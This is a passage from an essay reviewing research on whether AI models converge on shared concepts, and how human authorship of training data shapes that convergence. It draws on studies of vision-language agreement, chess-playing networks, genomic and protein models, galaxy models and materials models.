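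To test the idea, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They then listed the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to pictures on the first list. The score is the average share of the ten that matched, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

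Language models that were better at predicting text generally agreed more with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. But the highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16, which means that they shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Random lists of ten from the 1,024 pictures would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement hidden by noise or major differences.

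### What reporting does to the theory

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical account of how the convergence could happen. They consider a learner that represents two things as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict. The measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If 10% of kitchen scenes contain a kettle and 20% contain a cup, both would appear in 2% of scenes by chance. If both appear in 8%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is log 4. Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised world where every kind of observation records events completely, learners of this type learn the same similarities from pictures as from words.

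This measure can stay the same even when text omits some of what happened. Suppose writers mention half of the kettles and a quarter of the cups, and decide about each independently. Kettles and cups then each appear in 5% of descriptions, and they appear together in 1%. By chance they would appear together in 0.25%, so the ratio is still four. These omissions would badly distort an estimate of how many cups there are, but they can leave the relation between cups and kettles intact.

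The omissions that follow from Grice's maxim of quantity are different, because whether people mention one thing depends on the other. Bananas are usually yellow, but people leave out "yellow" because "banana" implies it. A learner that relied only on which words occur together would therefore underestimate how strongly the two are related, though the tests with bananas showed that large language models can do better. Human reporting distorts some relations more than others, and it may most distort those that everybody takes for granted.

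Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold when observations lose information. They suggest that models could then agree only up to a limit set by the information their data share. In a small test, longer and more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

### What the models would be converging on

Some critics accept the agreement but reject this explanation of it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. A defender could reply that the models are converging on a representation *of* the distribution, which seems to be what Huh and colleagues meant. Critics would still ask which representation that is.

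Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to raise a more general difficulty. Knowing what causes an internal state isn't enough to decide what it represents. Suppose a state becomes active when a camera shows a dog, and also when it shows a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent anything that looks like a dog in that light.

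Comparing two models' similarities doesn't settle this either, because both models could have the same ambiguous state. In the case of temperature, a language model's internal state might stand for how hot things are or for how people write about heat, and two models could agree perfectly in either case. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the model uses the state for. They conclude that the evidence so far fits the more modest claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

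### Newer tests of agreement

In 2026, several groups questioned how much agreement there was between models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures of agreement give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values a model uses to represent each input. When there are far more values than inputs, unrelated representations can make every input look almost equally different from every other. Two such models will seem to agree because the differences between inputs follow the same pattern in both.

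Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. If one model has 12 layers and the other has 32, that score is the best of 384 comparisons and is likely to look good by luck alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only agreement well above the scores from shuffled data. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from measures that compare all similarities at once. Vision and language models still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging only on which things are near each other.

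Even that agreement may be rough. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may produce the same nearest neighbours because nothing closer is available. If a collection contains three pictures of cars, any reasonably good model will group them. In a collection with thousands of cars, the nearest neighbours may be cars photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but captions about the same make in a language model.

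The researchers kept the original 1,024 pictures but looked for their neighbours in larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million pictures. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The largest collection came from a different source, which may account for part of the fall, but the score also dropped sharply with a million pictures from Wikipedia. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, stayed about as similar as before.

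Chance agreement falls much faster than the score as the collection grows. The score of 0.135 with 1,024 pictures is about 14 times chance, while the score of 0.008 with 15 million is more than 10,000 times chance. So the two models certainly have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that this isn't enough for convergence, because identical representations would share all ten neighbours however large the collection was.

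The scores stayed steady when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, for example to 10,000 out of a million. This suggests that the models agree about broad categories, such as which pictures show vehicles, but arrange the items within them differently. Neither newer and better language models nor richer captions closed the gap.

This is a serious problem for the claim that all models are approaching one representation, but less of one for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A caption that names a car's make usually omits the camera angle, so a language model can't arrange the pictures by angle. The theorem about natural latents doesn't cover such cases, because the two models have different observables. Broad agreement about vehicles fits the hypothesis, but human authorship would also produce it, since people both photograph vehicles and write about them.

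### Untrained models that agree

Untrained language models can appear more alike than trained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They mainly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly a model represents each pair of inputs, then checks how closely those similarities match between two models. Trained models scored an average of 0.612, while models with random internal numbers, which had never seen any text, scored 0.864.

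Training can't have caused the agreement between the untrained models, so Usama and Chang attribute much of the convergence to the models' architecture. The effect of width that Gröger and colleagues describe could also explain the agreement, because these models use more than a thousand values for each input and the comparison used only 800 problems. If so, the result would mainly show that CKA scores can be misleading.

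*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found the same reversal with CKA for two small models, but the opposite result with nearest neighbours.

| Study | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Nearest neighbours | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

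Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few unusually large values in the trained models dominate the CKA scores. Comparing nearest neighbours is less sensitive to such values because it depends only on the order of the similarities. By that measure, training made the models three to six times as similar. This is modest evidence that training produces some real agreement, since the comparison covers only one pair of models and a small set of words.

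It is less clear what the trained models agree about. In Usama and Chang's study, models had more similar representations of the problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than of those that most got right (0.830). If agreement came from representing reality accurately, we might expect the reverse. Mathematics did fit that expectation, scoring 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest, after seeing the results, that this is because there are fewer ways to do arithmetic correctly than to answer questions about science or common sense.

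Agreement was also much higher in the earlier layers (0.875), where models encode a problem, than in the later layers (0.274), where they work towards an answer. If the measure can be trusted, the models encode the same question similarly but differ in how they work towards an answer.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that models also agree more about words that people use more often. They treat each model's representation of a word as an estimate, like an opinion poll result, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. In their account, the error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer has an error about ten times as large.

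Human interests therefore affect agreement between models by determining the sample sizes. Models may agree more about "dog" than about "hornbeam" simply because people write more about dogs. But Bangachev and colleagues give no reason to think that "dog" is a worse description of the world as a result. With enough text about hornbeams, models might agree about them just as much.

### What people photograph

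Adding images would not fully remove the influence of human authors, because a person usually chooses where to point the camera. The walker who left most of the wood out of her post would probably photograph the deer too, and ignore the same mud and leaf litter. If a language model learned from her post and a vision model from her photograph, both would learn about deer partly because she chose to record them.

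A photograph records more than its photographer noticed. A walker's picture of a deer also shows the bark behind it, the shapes of the leaves and the direction of the light, though she might not have mentioned any of them. Her choices affect where she points the camera more than what appears in the frame. A vision model could therefore learn to distinguish beeches from hornbeams using pictures of deer, but it would still have few pictures taken inside rotting logs or at three in the morning.

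Developers then choose which images to train a model on. Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues both used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learns from images without captions. Its developers searched a large pool of web images for ones that resembled pictures in existing collections, including ImageNet. ImageNet's creators had gathered photographs to illustrate nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. English nouns therefore helped determine which images DINOv2 was trained on, even though its training used no text.

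Captions can bring in human selection more directly. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and in the comparisons by Huh and colleagues it agreed with language models more than other vision models did. This is to be expected, since people's descriptions had taught it which images belonged together. The tests of what captions leave out showed that such a model can also fail to use things that are plainly visible.

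Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from how often the colours occur near one another in photographs. The resulting arrangement was roughly the one that people perceive and that language models learn from text. But the photographs are not independent of human vision, because an ordinary digital camera records red, green and blue to match the three types of colour receptor in human eyes. A camera built for bees would also record ultraviolet light, and the colours in its pictures might have a different arrangement.

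Huh and colleagues note that researchers often want AI systems to reason and perform as people do. These researchers may therefore develop the designs that give human-like results and abandon the others, which would make the remaining models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

For these reasons, a vision model and a language model would be fairly likely to agree even if their shared concepts were goal-relative. Their agreement is probably still better evidence than agreement between two language models, which may have learned from many of the same pages. Even when a photographer and a writer choose the same subject, they may leave out different details.

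### Matching words with pictures

In *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems* (2020), Brett Roads and Bradley Love asked whether a learner could match words with objects without anyone pointing at an object and naming it. They found that similarities between words in text correspond closely enough to similarities between objects in images to help with this matching.

Suppose a learner knows from text that "spoon" is closely related to "bowl", that "bowl" is slightly related to "tractor", and that "spoon" is hardly related to "tractor". From photographs, the learner knows that objects X and Y often appear together, Y and Z occasionally, and X and Z almost never. The best match pairs X with "spoon", Y with "bowl" and Z with "tractor". Ten words and ten objects could be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so the learner would be very unlikely to pair them all correctly by luck.

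Roads and Love calculated one set of similarities between concepts from the words that occur together in text, and another from the objects that appear together in photographs. For several hundred concepts, pairing each word with the correct object made the two sets correspond better than almost any incorrect pairing did. The correct pairing stood out more when they included more concepts. They suggest that children may use this kind of information when they learn words.

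The result helps answer Nissani's thought experiment about the human and the ant. In practice, the pattern of relations between many concepts seems distinctive enough to suggest what most of the words refer to. A language model might therefore need very few shared observations to connect its concepts to the world.

Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are natural. Spoons and bowls appear together in both photographs and recipes because people eat soup. People had also decided that they were separate kinds of object before anyone counted them in photographs. A creature that never ate from dishes could learn that the two go together by watching people, but it might not have thought of either category without people to watch.

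### Whether more data would remove the selection

Someone who believes in convergence might accept all this and reply that current data are too narrow. A model could also learn from satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, and the effects of human selection might shrink as more such data were added.

The 2026 essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to a model's training data would not remove human influence from what it learns. People decide where satellites point and how much detail they record. Medical scans reflect the conditions that doctors want to diagnose, and the known structures of proteins depend on the techniques that scientists use to find them. On this view, these sources give a model a wider range of human measurements, but no access to the world apart from such measurements.

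The essay also questions whether data from every scale would fit into a single picture. Physicists use different theories for different conditions, and the theories don't always join smoothly where one takes over from another. So a model trained on everything might learn a patchwork of concepts that each work in their own area. The essay accepts that the environment strongly influences what models learn, and that broader data may well produce broader agreement. But it argues against treating agreement among models trained on human records as evidence about all capable minds.

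A reader of the essay replied that shared data can't be the whole explanation, because the order of events in the world also limits what a model can learn. The reader had trained models to recognise which things occur near one another in a sequence, and the signal fell by 95% when the sequences were shuffled. A related method found structure in gene-expression data, which records how active different genes are. These are one person's unpublished results. Shuffling would also destroy the order in a novel, where a human author chose what happens next, so the 95% drop doesn't separate the world's influence from the writer's.

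The best reply is that selection can determine which part of the world people record without determining the relations they find there. Choosing which area a satellite photographs doesn't change where the river runs. If other creatures photographed the same valley in less detail, for their own purposes, their photographs would still show the river in the same place. Similarly, mentioning kettles and cups at different rates didn't change the relation between them. To support premise 3, the essay would need to show that a different selection leads to rival concepts, but a narrow selection may lead only to gaps.

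This reply works best where two selections overlap, and it can't cover what both leave out. The essay's argument is therefore strongest for scales and places that people have barely measured. Its point about physics gives weaker support for goal-relativity, because even a patchwork of concepts could be natural. Temperature, for example, describes a jar of gas but not a single molecule.

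## What models learn from data that people did not write

A model that never learned from human writing is a better test of the argument from human authorship. If such a model has human concepts, it can't have learned them from text, so authorship can't be the whole explanation. How strongly the match supports the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on what else the model has in common with people.

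In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues gave much the same reason for studying a chess program. They added that people had also chosen the categories that some other networks had to recognise.

Some human choice remains in every case. People can influence the data, the goal of training and the search for concepts afterwards.

| What the model learns from | Choices in the data | Choices in the goal | Choices in the search |
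|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games against itself | Only the rules | People invented checkmate | Mostly concepts that players already had |
| DNA and protein sequences | Which species to sequence | Few, since the model fills in missing letters | Labels from biologists' databases |
| Pictures and spectra of galaxies | Telescopes, targets and processing | Varies, and most models learned from ordinary images | Quantities that astronomers use |
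| Molecules and materials | Which structures to simulate, and how | Often energies and forces | Few, since researchers mostly compared models with one another |

DNA and protein sequences come closest to data without an author. Chess has the most human goal, but researchers have studied the concepts that models learn from it in the most detail.

### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and a neural network whose internal numbers were random. The network estimates the best moves in a position and the likely result. A search program uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search rates highest and the result of each game.

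McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple one assigns 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers had written down what to value in a position. They added 116 of their own. They ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a linear probe for each concept. As controls, they fitted probes to the bare board position and to random numbers.

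Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board. The probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variation in that score. Other probes could detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen or faced checkmate on the next move. Many of the concepts began to emerge about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, and a second run produced similar results.

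The probes failed for some concepts, especially ones about pawns, though the method may have been part of the reason. At least some of the mismatch between the probes and Stockfish came from how Stockfish and AlphaZero search. In all 12 of the positions where a probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its formula for scoring a position doesn't have to allow for the capture, but AlphaZero's network does.

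These results show that a network can learn human chess concepts without human text. They don't show that the concepts are independent of goals, because AlphaZero was trained to win the same game that human players try to win. In losing chess, players try to get rid of all their pieces, and the king has no special status. A program that played it would not need the concept of king safety, but it would still need to represent which pieces could capture which.

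Human concepts may also be harder to find in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, trained on another chess program's evaluations rather than through self-play. They used probes to look for six concepts, such as control of the centre. The probes were right about 70% to 85% of the time in the early layers, but only 50% (chance) to 65% in layer 15 of 18.

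Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers use "alien" representations. But McGrath and colleagues also found that probes for threats became less accurate in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggested that the network might have finished using the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

Lomasov and colleagues also tried Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. Both the network and the probes had been trained on ordinary chess, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

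### Concepts that grandmasters lacked

A search limited to human concepts will miss any others that a model has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and chess players didn't, without specifying them in advance.

When AlphaZero searches, it compares good and bad ways to continue from a position. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity that separated the better continuations from the worse ones. To test whether each direction was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. A direction passed if the weaker version then chose more of the stronger version's moves in other positions. They also discarded directions that activity from human games could explain just as well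 as activity from AlphaZero's own games.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test of teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates and the test of novelty removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, about 175 out of 10,000 candidates would pass both.

Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new positions, and all four did better. With so few participants, though, some of the gain could have come from practice or a better feel for AlphaZero's general style.

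The study suggests that human chess knowledge had gaps even after centuries of analysis, and that experts could begin to fill them. This fits the view that minds with different histories more often lack each other's concepts than have competing ones. But the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another version of AlphaZero, so the result doesn't show that people could learn most of what the network had learned. Many of the directions they rejected may not have been useful concepts.

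### DNA and proteins

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, called nucleotides, and no one wrote it to describe anything. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a model released in 2025, learns to predict the next nucleotide much as a language model predicts the next token. People chose which species to sequence, and for safety reasons Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants. But these choices hardly affected the order of the nucleotides in the remaining genomes.

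Evo 2's developers looked for concepts inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, with only a few active at any point. They reported features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps in its final RNA message and the parts it cuts out. Other features matched elements of protein structure, sites where proteins attach to DNA, and prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside a bacterium's genome.

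*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, describes a later test of Evo 2's prophage feature. In some genomes the feature was active exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The feature had emerged without any labels, but it did nearly as well as a classifier built on Evo 2, which scored 0.680.

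Protein models often learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Even when they learn only from sequences, they come to encode a protein's three-dimensional structure, according to *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models*. A protein is a chain that folds up, which brings distant parts together. If a change to one amino acid spoils its fit with another, a change to the other may restore it, so amino acids that touch tend to change together as species evolve. Information about which ones touch therefore helps a model predict the hidden amino acids.

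Researchers have measured this using attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on some parts of a sequence when it processes another. *From conservation scores to language models* reports the best results. In one component of a protein model, 63% of the strongest connections joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. Up to 51% of attention went to binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, compared with a background rate of 4.8%. These figures come from the components that matched best, but the gap between 63% and 1.3% is too large to be explained by a lucky choice of component. The figures don't prove that a model relies on structure to make its predictions.

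A model with no body and no biology textbooks in its training data learned to represent which parts of a protein touch, because that helps it predict sequences. This is probably the best evidence that some human concepts are natural. But contact between amino acids is a scientific concept that people developed to explain how proteins work, so the result doesn't make it any more likely that "weed" or "room temperature" is natural.

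### Features that researchers can name

Researchers usually identify a feature by comparing it with labels that biologists have already made. One common score for such a match is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's active sites that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled sites where the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active at 100 sites that all have the same function. If biologists have labelled all 100, the feature scores 1. If they have labelled only 20, precision falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.33, although the feature has not changed. If they have labelled none, nothing distinguishes it from a feature that is active at random.

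Biologists' labels are far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding them by experiment is slow. The label of Evo 2's prophage feature, f/19746, suggests that there are at least nearly 20,000 other features. For *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, researchers trained new sparse autoencoders on Evo 2's activity, with between 2,048 and 32,768 features, and checked the results against a list of 15 biologically relevant features from earlier work. Even the smallest autoencoder had more than 130 times as many features as that list.

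The number of features that match nothing known would therefore depend on gaps in biologists' databases as well as on the model. Some unmatched features may be discoveries. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies (small antibody fragments) can withstand. Features linked to heat resistance picked out known causes of stability, such as certain chemical bonds, but also amino acids that no one had connected with it. Experts had to interpret the features by hand, and these amino acids are still only candidate causes of stability.

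### Galaxies seen through different telescopes

Models can also learn from data recorded by scientific instruments. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models on pictures of galaxies from three surveys and on spectra, which record how bright a galaxy is at each wavelength. Only two of the families had learned mainly from astronomical data. The others had learned from ordinary images, video and text, so human choices had affected their training even though people did not write the data used in the tests.

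The researchers used linear probes to predict each galaxy's mass in stars, how fast it forms new stars relative to its mass, and its redshift, which is how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth. Models that gave more accurate predictions also tended to agree more about which galaxies were most alike. This trend held even between models that processed pictures and a model that had learned only from spectra, two very different kinds of data about the same galaxies. Measures that compare all similarities at once mostly showed no such trend, which supports the proposal by Gröger and colleagues that models converge only on which things are near each other.

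Larger models were more alike in 51 of 69 comparisons outside the DINOv3 family, but in only 9 of 27 within it. The smaller DINOv3 models had been trained to imitate one large model, and as they increased in size, they became more like that model and less like models from other families. A model's training target can therefore outweigh any general tendency to converge.

Instruments also record some things more often than others. Distant galaxies look faint, so a telescope detects them only if they are unusually bright, which usually means massive. In the study's sample, more distant galaxies tended to be more massive, and the probes reflected this in every model. Most of the models had never trained on galaxies, so the pattern probably came from the sample used to fit the probes.

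In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) found that models' representations can agree about neighbours without encoding physical properties in the same way. They compared how 36 models represented the same galaxies in data from different surveys, and all 139 comparisons showed some agreement about neighbours. They then fitted a formula to predict redshift from a model's representations of one survey's pictures, and applied it unchanged to the representations of the other survey's pictures. The formula explained about half the variation in redshift within a survey, but between surveys it always did worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

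The redshift result shows that two representations can have the same neighbours without being interchangeable. Similarly, two maps of a town can show the same houses as neighbours even if one has north at the top and the other has it on the left. The rule "further up the page is further north" works on the first map but fails on the second unless someone rotates it first. The redshift result is consistent with natural latents, because the theorem about translation establishes only that one latent is a function of the other.

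It is also unclear how much of the agreement concerns physics. Most of the agreement remained when Duraphe and colleagues removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift. Some of it might come from a galaxy's tilt, for example, since both telescopes see the galaxy from the same side. But Borrell and colleagues found that removing the directions for their three properties reduced agreement in all 21 pairs of models they tried, so physical properties probably account for some of it.

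Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined the representations of 22 models, and the combination outperformed every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes. A more varied set of models gave better results. If the models had fully converged, combining them would have helped little. Smith and Sourav regard each model as a noisy view of a common structure, in which case combining them cancels some of the noise. But the combination would also do better if each model had learned something that the others had missed.

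### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters that lists its atoms and bonds, and others take the position of each atom in space. On small molecules, some pairs with one model of each type had more similar representations than any pair of a vision model and a language model that Huh and colleagues had tested. Materials models that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's.

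One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them in an unusual way. It did much worse than a more typical model on a wider range of chemistry. This roughly fits Wentworth's view that specialised minds can do without some natural abstractions, but the evidence comes from only one model.

For materials like those in their training data, models trained on the same data were more alike, even with different designs, than models that shared a design but were trained on different data. This supports premise 2 for data other than text, because people had chosen which materials went into each dataset. The models also learned from calculations that approximate how electrons behave, so models trained on the same approximation could agree partly because they had learned the same errors.

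Edamadaka and colleagues then gave materials models large molecules unlike anything most of the models had learned from. Nearly all of them predicted energy badly, but their representations were more alike than before, according to measures that compare whole representations. Models can therefore agree because they have left out much the same information, and someone who measured only their agreement might wrongly conclude that the models had discovered something about matter.

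### One world and several kinds of writer

A controlled experiment could separate the influence of the world from that of human interests. Researchers would simulate a world whose workings they knew completely, have several groups of agents with different interests write about it, and train a model on each group's writing.

Suppose the world contains thousands of ponds, and a pond's temperature affects its ice, its plants and how fast its fish swim. One group of agents likes ponds below 5°C and the other likes ponds between 20°C and 25°C. Each group calls the ponds it likes "good" and the rest "bad", and neither has a word for temperature. Both groups call ponds at 10°C and 15°C bad. Would a model trained on their writing still distinguish these ponds and order them by temperature?

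| Test | If concepts follow the world | If concepts follow interests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models trained on different groups' writing | Similar | Different |
| Compare a text-trained model with one trained on a full record of the ponds | Similar | Different |
| Look at ponds that both groups call bad | In order of temperature | Mixed together |
| Teach a model what the other group means by "good" | A few examples are enough | It needs many |

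The agents would have to mention some effects of temperature, such as slow fish, because otherwise no model could recover the order. Researchers could vary how often the agents mention these effects to measure how much selection a model can correct for. They would also need to train several models on the same writing to see how much models differ by chance.

A world without natural abstractions would make a good control. If the world were a grid of random colours, as in the pixel game, any grouping a model learned should come from the writers' interests. If the tests still suggested that the concepts came from the world, the tests would be flawed.

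People would still influence the result by designing the world. If a designer included a tidy variable such as temperature, the result would be more likely to support the natural abstraction hypothesis. Giving the agents ready-made words would also build in concepts, so it would be better to let them develop their own words, as the neural networks in the colour-naming games did.

None of the studies of chess, biology, astronomy or chemistry included this experiment. Edamadaka and colleagues came closest by comparing models of the same design trained on different data, but their datasets covered different materials, and the experiment requires different descriptions of the same materials. Park's models of cities learned different tasks about a single map, but their training data came from fixed geometric questions rather than from writers who chose what to mention.

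A simpler version of the experiment would use chess and need no writers. Researchers have already used AlphaZero to test new chess variants, so they could train one network on ordinary chess and another on losing chess, then probe both for the same concepts. Both networks should represent which pieces can capture which. If only the network trained on ordinary chess represented king safety, that would be a clear example of a goal-relative concept in a model that had learned nothing from human text.
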